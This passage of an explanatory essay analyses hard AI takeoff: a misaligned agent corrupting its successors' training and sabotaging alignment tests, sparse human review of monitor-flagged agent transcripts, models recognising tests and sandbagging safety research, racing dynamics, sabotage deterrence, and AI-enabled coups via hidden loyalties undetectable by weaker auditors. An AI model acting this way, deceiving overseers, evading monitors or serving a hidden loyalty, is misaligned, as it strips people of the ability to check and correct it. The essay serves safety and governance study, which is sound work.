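A developer might unknowingly give research work to a misaligned agent. The agent could tamper with the data that trains its successor, or with the reward model, which scores the successor's behaviour during training. It could also sabotage the tests meant to reveal misalignment. The developer would then trust the successor and give it more of the work. Each generation would be more capable than the last, and so better able to repeat the process. As Ord puts it, a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it.

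Such a cycle is still hypothetical, and it doesn't require a hard takeoff. Pistillo and colleagues say that these risks could begin today. Speed makes them worse by leaving people less time to examine each generation. If a new generation arrived every two weeks, developers would have very little time to find the fault before it also affected the systems they used to look for it.

People already check very little of what AI agents do inside these companies. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, which is at most roughly 0.0001% of all agent activity. This fraction overstates the problem, because the monitors pick out suspicious cases. But the monitors are also AI systems, and a person sees a problem only if a monitor flags it first.

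Faster research also makes human review a larger share of the total time. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, including two for human review. Skipping the review would save 20% of the time. If AI makes the other eight days of work ten times as fast, the round takes 2.8 days, and skipping the review would save about 70%. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions are waiting for a person about 80% of the time. A company competing with others therefore has a growing reason to remove human checks just as its systems become more dangerous.

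People still control the most important checks, however. Pistillo and colleagues find that humans set the overall direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model. They expect companies to begin delegating some of these decisions soon.

### Using AI for safety research

AI could also do the safety research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. They assume these systems would cost about as much to run as today's. They also cite a study in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to one alignment problem than human experts had.

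Going from thousands of researchers to millions multiplies labour by about a thousand, which could easily supply the labour needed in the example with an eight-month window. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her estimate for Anthropic, making research nine times as fast on the same compute takes 81 times as much labour. A developer could also move compute from its other projects to safety.

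It is harder to tell whether alignment research is any good than whether a model has become more capable. Developers can often see capability gains in test results, but alignment researchers have to predict how a system will behave in situations it hasn't met yet, including ones where it could misbehave without being caught. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

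A developer also can't fully trust safety research from a system that may be misaligned. Such a system could do the work badly on purpose, as the AI Agent-4 seems to do in the scenario *AI 2027*, or approve experiments that waste time. If people check every result, the research can go only as fast as they can check it. They could leave the checking to other AI systems, but then they would need a reason to trust those systems.

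Using AI to do safety research weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. It would help most if the first systems able to do this research were still weak enough for people to check, and if developers spent months using them for it before building anything stronger. A hard takeoff would make it difficult to set aside that much time.

### A century of change in a decade

AI could also speed up the rest of science and technology, and institutions would have to deal with the results. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and first test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War begins and ends within about seven months, and people walk on the Moon in 1929.

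If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted about 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

If people also thought, talked and learned ten times as fast, history would just have gone by more quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did over the century, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to understand them.

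"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concludes that AI is more likely than not to produce a century of progress in a decade, unless countries agree to slow down. The paper estimates that this would take roughly a thousand times as much research effort, or 10,000 times after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. AI's total research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by about 4%. Even the paper's conservative projection is a ten-millionfold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

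The result depends heavily on whether ideas can replace experiments. It is also an average across all fields, so mathematics and computing could supply much of the progress while drug development moved more slowly. The burden on institutions would then be less even than the historical comparison suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect enormous benefits from a century of progress in a decade, and they don't claim that the faster pace would make it worse. But they also expect that people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions too quickly.

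### How much time institutions would have

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, while members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms.

The calculation uses average returns from three areas of AI research and assumes that compute and data don't limit progress. The returns are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the likely range includes values at which progress would slow down instead. It also sets λ, the exponent for research labour, at 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Most models assume that it less than doubles it. With λ at 0.6 and the same returns to research, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months.

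Even three years would be short for some institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and that superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians serve for years at a time, and replacing the head of a company can take months or longer. Officials who don't already know the background when a takeoff begins may not have time to learn it.

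Chan and colleagues distinguish dangers by how quickly a defence can follow. In cybersecurity, AI can find weaknesses for attackers and repair them for defenders, so both sides might speed up together. Biology is less favourable to defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient. A model that can help design a virus might also arrive before the safeguards against misuse.

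Even in cybersecurity, AI finds fixes faster than people can put them into use. An AI might write a fix in a minute, but a hospital may still need to test it, get approval and choose a time to restart its computers. Attackers don't need approval, so they can act during that delay.

Institutions could also use AI to summarise evidence, draft rules, predict their effects and help negotiators find deals both sides would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that British and American civil servants who do sensitive work can't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments could fix this before a takeoff. They could also agree emergency plans in advance, so that officials would only have to decide when to activate them.

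Many institutional delays are choices, unlike the time a vaccine takes to produce immunity. In an emergency, governments can shorten consultations or pass a law in a few days, which weakens the claim that protective work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. But consultations and debates also help people find mistakes and object to abuses of power. A government that skips them to keep up with AI may respond in time but lose some of that protection.

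### What can wait for superintelligence

One view is that only alignment needs attention now, because people could ask an aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems, and if alignment fails, the superintelligence takes over and those problems no longer matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand just before AI makes the search much faster.

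Some problems arise before a superintelligence can help with them. AI might be able to spread convincing falsehoods before it can help society resist them. A group could also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government, and then control the superintelligence that was supposed to restore the balance of power.

Other opportunities disappear as soon as people know who is ahead. Suppose the United States and China each think they might lose the race to superintelligence. Each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, so they have a reason to agree on a division in advance. After one has won, it has much less reason to share. A hard takeoff leaves less time to reach such an agreement, and negotiators may have only months once the takeoff begins.

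MacAskill and Moorhouse mention advanced nanotechnology as a problem that can mostly wait, because it will probably arrive late in the process.

### When falling behind becomes dangerous

Protection can fall further behind without anything going wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor, restrict and stop it. They write it as:

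gap = AI capability − control capacity

There is no agreed scale for either quantity, so the equation can't be used to calculate a level of risk. A growing gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with, and a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous. The danger depends on which actions a system can take and whether people can stop it in time. For example, a developer might keep a very capable system safe by giving it few permissions, while a weaker one with access to a power grid could be dangerous.

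The argument from time also assumes that developers won't wait for protective work to catch up. If every developer paused at each stage until it did, AI would progress only as fast as that work, and the takeoff would probably no longer be hard. Competition makes this difficult. Pistillo and colleagues cite AI companies' own expectation that an early lead could become lasting once models help build their successors. Agreements and laws could give rivals a reason to wait together, and some people argue that a sudden threshold would be easier to regulate than gradual change.

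Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, questions how much the debate about an intelligence explosion matters in practice. In his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he wrote that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. Rapid but steady progress could create the same weapons, economic disruption and difficulty in controlling systems more capable than humans, and might not feel very different to people living through it.

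Smith is right that steady progress wouldn't remove these problems. But his dates are 13 years apart, which is more than enough time for 24 months of protective work, even if AI doesn't speed it up. His objection is stronger if steady progress is nearly as fast as an explosion. Suppose that steady progress reaches superintelligence in three years and an explosion reaches it in eight months. The explosion would then matter only for protective work that takes between eight months and three years, because shorter work would be ready in both cases and longer work would be late in both.

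Extra time helps only if people can do useful work in it. Good described the intelligence explosion sixty years ago, and developers still have no clear method for making AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. For most of those years, researchers had no capable systems to test their ideas on. They could achieve much more in a month shortly before superintelligence than in a month in 1966, because they would have such systems to study and good reason to study them. A hard takeoff would leave fewer of those later months.

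## How a lead could become dominance

The project that entered a hard takeoff first could finish it before its rivals had properly begun. It might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project could have this advantage and never use it. If it used the advantage to remove every rival permanently, the result would be a singleton, a world order led by one decision-making body that no rival can challenge. Bostrom's term covers a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, or even a set of global rules strong enough to enforce themselves.

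In his argument, the leading project pulls far ahead, its rivals fail to copy it in time, its better AI gives it military or economic power over everyone else, and the project decides to use that power. If any of these steps fails, a hard takeoff ends with several powerful projects instead of one.

### How a short lead grows

Bostrom compared the likely length of a takeoff with the gaps between rivals in past technology races. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted badly, including the fission bomb, the first satellites and long-range missiles. The second country trailed the first by very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A takeoff of days or weeks is shorter than any of these gaps, so the first project would probably finish before the second one started. A takeoff of decades is much longer than all of them, so many projects would go through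 it at the same time. If a takeoff lasts several months, either could happen.

A project can win decisively even when its rival's takeoff overlaps with its own. In Bostrom's example, each takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. An AI takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

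A simpler calculation shows the same effect. Suppose two projects progress at the same ordinary pace, with one four months ahead. AI then takes over the leader's research and makes it ten times as fast. Four months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader's speed-up began, but the leader has since made forty months' worth of ordinary progress.

What happens next depends on the rival. The table assumes that the leader continues at ten times the old pace and that, as in the earlier examples, research speed rises with the 0.6 power of compute. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute therefore moves at 3.8 times the old pace.

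| What the rival does after four months | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the old pace | 40 months of ordinary progress | 76 |
| Speeds up tenfold | 40 | 40 |
| Speeds up, with a fifth of the compute | 40 | 65 |
| Steals the leader's model, with equal compute | 0 | 0 |
| Steals the leader's model, with a fifth of the compute | 0 | 25 |

If the rival speeds up too, the gap stops growing but doesn't close, even though the rival was never more than four months behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first.

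The advantage a lead gives therefore depends on how fast the leader is improving at the time. At the recent pace, with software efficiency doubling about every three months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 2.5 times as efficient as its rival's. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, software efficiency doubles ten times in 7.5 months. If both projects follow that curve, a four-month lead makes the leader's software 73 times as efficient as its rival's when the leader completes its tenth doubling. A two-month lead makes it 11 times as efficient, and a one-month lead 3.5 times.

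These differences matter because the AI Futures Project recently estimated the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. Elevenfold efficiency would give a company eleven times as much AI labour as its closest rival with the same compute. That is a large advantage, but it is far from obvious that it would be enough to dominate the world. The gap would also close if the leader reached a limit on how far its software could improve, since the rival would reach the same limit two months later.

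### Whether rivals could copy the leader

Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's view on the grounds that useful ideas spread between teams, and evidence from recent AI development supports him. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind.

A three-month lag is less reassuring during a takeoff, though, because the leader would make far more progress in that time. Epoch's comparison also covers only released models. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, rivals couldn't study them or train on their answers, and the true lag would be longer than the one outsiders could measure.

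The most detailed reply to the view that ideas spread too easily is Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about 4 months and 3 years.

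Critics told him that a project could get so far ahead only by inventing more than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. More ideas also mean faster research, so its advantage grows. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in this gradual scenario.

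Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, rivals can catch up in less than four months. His argument required the leader to still be three years ahead at the faster pace, which would take 3,000 secret ideas.

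The correction matters most when the leader gets most of its progress from outside. Kokotajlo's example is a project that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and takes 90% from public research. Because public research also speeds up the rival, the rival's delay shrinks dramatically. In a hard takeoff driven by software, a company's own AI might do most of the research it uses, so much less of its progress would come from public research. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage would probably be possible if a single company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

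Leaks might also fail to keep up with research. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs had decades to smuggle out blueprints. In a takeoff they would have months, and Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. If research were ten times as fast and a secret still took six months to get out, it would arrive behind by as much research as used to take five years. In his later review, he was unsure whether this would be enough to preserve a lead.

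But a spy gains more by stealing a finished AI model than by stealing a weapon design. Soviet agents worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb, partly because it had to produce the material. An AI model is a file of numbers (its weights) that a thief with enough suitable chips can run immediately. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, this is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks American safety efforts will be mostly irrelevant if others can steal the weights of an AGI.

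As the table shows, theft closes the gap at once, but the gap reopens if the thief has less compute. The thief gets only the current model and would have to break in again for the next one. Bostrom thought the leader could become harder to rob as it relied more on AI, because it would have fewer disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or hire away. That assumes the AI is loyal to the project, and its developers may be unable to check whether it is.

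Rivals could also pool their efforts. With the same 0.6 exponent, ten equal projects that merged would move about four times as fast as one alone, so they still couldn't match a leader moving at ten times the old pace. Kokotajlo doubted that such a coalition would form easily, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that controlled the supply of new chips might do better by refusing to sell them to the leader, at least if the takeoff lasted long enough for new chips to matter.

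### From better AI to power over others

If the leader does pull away, it will have much better software than anyone else, but armies and economies consist mostly of physical things. Forty months of progress in AI doesn't bring equal progress in aircraft or missiles. If a weapons factory takes two years to build, a four-month lead will end long before the factory produces its first weapon. Kokotajlo's historical examples involve countries that already had the new ships and planes, so they are little help in estimating how quickly a company with a superb AI could get its own.

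Christiano argued that even a huge rise in productivity might not make a team dominant, in a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter under the post *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would account for only a modest part of world output. He thought AI looked better suited to business than to war, and that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take other people's.

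He did allow for an exception if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then have 90% of them after everyone revalued what they owned. He considered this fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

A superintelligence could also gain power without factories. It could break into the computer systems that control weapons, money and electricity, or persuade the people in charge of them. It could also damage rival projects, which may be the most important use of a short lead. Delaying competitors by a year would turn a four-month lead into a sixteen-month one, which may give the leader time to build the factories. Bostrom wrote that the leader could make its control permanent by disabling competing projects.

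The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are a standard example of a small force defeating millions. Other members of the reading group objected that much of the Spanish success was due to European diseases and that many local people had fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too, so its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI. In his later review, he pictured a company taking over the American government from within, through lobbying and activism rather than force. By then Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but he still doubted that a company could.

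The last step from better AI to dominance is easiest for a project that already has a powerful state behind it. A company acting alone would need an AI that is extremely good at hacking or persuasion, and its own government would have to leave the project alone. Bostrom expected governments to seize such projects if they saw a takeoff coming.

### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who proposed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. In 1946, the American government instead offered to hand its monopoly to an international agency under the United Nations. The offer, known as the Baruch Plan, required the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their vetoes on nuclear matters.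 Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

The United States might not have won even if it had tried. One participant in the reading group thought a few bombs, quickly followed by more, would have been enough for world domination. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing several cities might not have defeated it. An advantage can seem more decisive in hindsight or from a distance than it was.

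Bostrom thought a misaligned AI would show less restraint than a government. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, one of his reasons was that people don't like to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. A government offered a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction would almost certainly refuse. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last might accept, because it could gain far more by ruling the world than it could lose.

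Even a cautious leader would know that its advantage was temporary. If a rival will match its AI in four months, the leader must either act before then or accept that the rival will have the same power. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this pressure to that of a country that has nuclear weapons and expects its enemy to have them next year. The country can win now, or give up its advantage and live through a cold war. With superintelligence, the temptation to act could be stronger, because the leader might be able to replace a hostile government without bloodshed.

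### Who gains from each feedback loop

All of this assumes that software drives the takeoff. In that case, Davidson and colleagues expect whoever starts with the most AI chips and the best algorithms to improve fastest. Others can't do much to catch up, because the main resources are already in place and take years to build. Most AI compute and most frontier developers are in the United States, so a software explosion is most likely to happen there. A large enough explosion could concentrate power in that country, or even in one company.

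If progress also depends on better chips, other countries would have some influence. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have companies that the leader couldn't easily replace. These countries wouldn't control the best AI, but they could slow its development by withholding equipment, or demand something in return for supplying it.

If progress depends on building more chip factories, it also depends on mines, power stations, construction companies and robots. Davidson and colleagues think this scenario would spread power most widely. It would favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, and perhaps authoritarian governments in general, which can approve projects fast and make their populations save more.

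A lead in software would count for less in this case. Suppose that every country's stock of robots and factories doubles every year. A country that starts with four times as much industry as another is two doublings, or two years, ahead. A four-month head start is only a third of a doubling, which makes a country's stock about 26% larger than it would otherwise be. Unlike factories, ideas can also leak to a rival overnight. The country with the larger industrial base would therefore probably overtake one that had invented the technology first.

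The two kinds of lead could belong to different countries. An American company might win a software explosion that stalls after a thousandfold improvement, as in the bumpy scenario, while China is better placed for the industrial phase that follows. Whether the software loop can reach superintelligence by itself therefore matters as much for the balance of power as for speed.

### How the expectation of winning affects safety

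The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is dangerous even if nobody achieves one, because people who believe that the winner will take everything have good reason to hurry. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and concludes that democracies must build it before China does. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

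*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this could affect safety. Each team in the model has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and µ (mu). It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

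Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e = 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose µ and e both equal 1, and neither of two teams knows how capable either of them is. If both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, or 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team therefore has a reason to change. If both chose a higher s, each would benefit from lowering it. At s = 0.8, for example, a team making the same cut would gain 0.008 and lose only 0.005.

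Both teams are behaving rationally, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these results for other cases:

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
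| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every column. The danger also falls when skill matters more than cutting corners, because skipping precautions then gains a team less. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. The winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that had no need to take risks.

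Surprisingly, teams take the least risk when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A weak team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead and e = 1, it can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because above that the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

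The model represents the expectation of a decisive lead as enmity, e. Enmity is low if the loser of the race can still trade with the winner, run its own AI and keep its independence, because a rival's success is then only a disappointment. It is close to 1 if the loser expects to be permanently at the winner's mercy. A hard takeoff would make the prize more one-sided, so expecting one would make teams more reckless. Ord lists a greater likelihood of a winner-takes-all outcome among the reasons why countries or companies might restrict recursive self-improvement.

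In the model, a large, visible lead lets the leader be careful, but such a lead could also turn into dominance. Keeping several projects level would make dominance less likely but give each project a stronger reason to cut corners.

Real developers don't know exactly how much safety they give up for each month they gain, and they disagree about how dangerous their systems are. The model also treats the race as a single choice, with no chance to bargain or to see what others are doing and respond. Its percentages therefore aren't forecasts, but it does show that teams can end up in a very dangerous race without being careless or ignorant.

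### Deterrence by sabotage

States that expect to lose such a race could instead try to stop the leader. Alexander argues that a country whose enemy is about to get a decisive weapon must either surrender or try something desperate to destroy the enemy's programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that this threat could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

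They reason that any major power able to stop a rival from gaining or losing control of superintelligence would do so. Thezvi's commentary, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, gives the military reasons, such as drone swarms and decisive cyberweapons, and adds an economic one. If AI can do most work, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much AI it can run.

Data centres are large, expensive and easy to damage. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the buildings. Since every power could do this to the others, a bid for dominance would probably fail, so none would have much reason to attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the major powers are already in this position. They recommend making it more stable by stating clearly which actions would provoke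 which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals verify what each project is doing.

Sabotage would be especially effective against a fast-moving leader, even if it only stopped the project temporarily. If a project is progressing at ten times the old pace, a four-month interruption loses it forty months of progress at the old pace and eliminates a four-month lead.

But the attacker has to notice the takeoff in time, and a software explosion could happen inside buildings that look the same as they did the year before. If spies needed two months to confirm what was happening and their government took another month to act, the project would make thirty months of progress in those three months. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem, because it threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on an intelligence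 assessment about software.

The trigger for the strike is also hard to define. AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, and there is no obvious point at which this becomes a bid for dominance. If the threshold is vague, a leader may expect to get away with slightly more each month, and a nervous rival may attack a project that was no threat. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, so a threat to do so may not be believable. Milder attacks might cause only a short delay, particularly if the leader keeps copies of its models and can move its work elsewhere.

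A policy of sabotage also gives each country a reason to hide, scatter and fortify its data centres, which would make verification harder. And the threat could stop working during the takeoff, because an AI much better than people at computer security could fix the weaknesses that rivals were relying on. If a country waited for clear evidence before launching a cyberattack, the attack might fail.

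## Why concentrated control is a danger even if the AI obeys

If sabotage fails and the leading project keeps its advantage, what happens next depends on the people who run it. If they have solved alignment, the AI won't pursue aims of its own, but it will follow their intentions even if those are bad.

In a hard takeoff, very few people will probably have this control. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, ten to twenty executives and officials supervise the superintelligence. The number could be smaller at a company whose chief executive can give the system orders alone. A takeoff of eight months leaves little time for an election, a new law or a court case about who should be in charge, so whoever controls the project at the start will probably still control it at the end.

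### Rulers who no longer need other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the ministries, and workers to produce food, weapons and tax revenue. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up in less than a week. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

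If AI could do all the work, the people who control it would no longer need workers who might refuse orders. An AI that obeys them won't go on strike or warn a newspaper. Workers would also lose influence because a government that gets its income from AI has less reason to bargain with taxpayers.

Suppose that a plot fails if anyone whose help it needs refuses and exposes it, and that each person decides independently. Its chance of success then falls with each additional person it needs who might refuse.

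| People whose help the plot needs | Chance of success if each has a 10% chance of refusing | Chance of success if each has a 1% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 500 | Almost none | 0.7% |

Coups can survive some refusals, though people refuse more readily once others have. A plot that needs five people is still much safer for the plotters than one that needs 500, even if they can choose all 500 carefully.

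This danger would take time to develop fully. A takeoff that happens mostly in software wouldn't produce millions of robots within eight months, so most soldiers and police officers would still be human when it ended. The leader would still have to persuade, deceive or pay some of them. A superintelligence could help with that, and many people might obey because their orders looked routine and they couldn't see the plan behind them.

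Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, which could replace the check that human conscience provided. But the AI would then no longer obey its controllers in everything, and the people it was meant to restrain might decide how to train it.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

The most detailed study of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). It concludes that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. It examines three ways AI would make this easier.

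One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president or general could replace human staff with AI systems that answer only to him. He wouldn't need to hide this, since he could present it as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign rival. Once the systems ran enough of the army and the government, he could ignore a court or cancel an election, and nobody in a position to stop him would object.

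The head of an AI project could also give its systems a hidden loyalty, training them to serve him secretly while they appeared to serve their users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army has deployed them. The project head wouldn't need to hold public office, because other institutions would buy and deploy the systems themselves.

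The remaining danger is exclusive access to the best systems. A few executives or officials might be the only people who can use AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. They could use it to gain power until they were able to stage a coup.

A hard takeoff worsens the risk from exclusive access more than it worsens the other two risks. The faster research goes, the further a company's internal model pulls ahead of what everyone else can use, even if the delay before release stays the same. Companies can also have legitimate reasons for such a delay, so an executive who wanted a monopoly wouldn't have to admit it. As AI takes over the research, fewer employees need to know what the best system can do.

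Hidden loyalties would also become more dangerous. Investigators would have less time to look for them, and an AI that had one could pass it on to any successor it built. Auditors might be using models far weaker than the one they were auditing. Someone with exclusive access to a superintelligence could ask it to design a loyalty that no weaker system could detect. However, a hidden loyalty gives its owner little power until other institutions rely on the system, and they usually take longer than a few months to do so.

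Of the routes to concentrated control, AI that is openly loyal to a leader depends least on a hard takeoff. A government needs years to replace its soldiers and officials with AI, and the public can see it happening. In some ways a slow takeoff makes this route easier, because each small replacement looks reasonable. Slower progress therefore protects less against a president who already controls the army than against a company with a secret lead.

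Anyone who attempts such a coup could cause an AI takeover instead of his own if he is wrong about the AI's obedience. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a person who lets AI seize power on his behalf makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. He has to trust the AI with the takeover, and he can't easily use other people to watch it while he is plotting against them.

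### What lock-in would require

Dictatorships have always ended eventually. A ruler dies and his heirs fight, the population revolts, a foreign army invades, the economy falls too far behind, or the rulers decide to change course. Lock-in, a state in which one set of rulers or values becomes very hard to ever change, could last only if AI prevented nearly all of these endings.

AI could fairly directly prevent some of the things that end regimes. A developer can copy an AI system exactly, store the copies in different places and compare them to find errors, so the system could still be enforcing its founder's instructions centuries after his death. It could watch the whole population and stop a revolt while people were still only talking about it. If AI does the research and the work, the economy no longer needs educated people who are free to exchange ideas. If the regime is a singleton,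 meaning a single power that controls the whole world, there is no foreign power left to invade it.

Even one remaining threat makes a regime much less likely to last. If a regime faces five kinds of threat, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any given year, it has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If AI removes four of the threats, that chance rises to 37%, but the regime still has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it must reduce the total risk to about 0.07% a year.

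The hardest threats to remove may come from the rulers. Several people who share control can quarrel, and even a single ruler can change his mind. If he tells the AI to ignore his later changes of mind, he loses control of it. Someone will also have to interpret his instructions in situations he never imagined. If the AI does this, its interpretation could gradually drift from what he meant. But a singleton could slow this drift by refusing to upgrade its AI, since it would have no competitor to keep up with.

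Few people would object if a world government permanently banned slavery or biological weapons. But lock-in is risky even under well-meaning rulers, because people are often confident about moral views that their descendants reject. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. Rulers today may be making equally serious mistakes without knowing it, and under lock-in nobody could correct them.

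### OpenAI's emails about a hard takeoff

The founders of OpenAI discussed these problems years before they had a product. Their emails became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's posts about it, and a LessWrong user compiled them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

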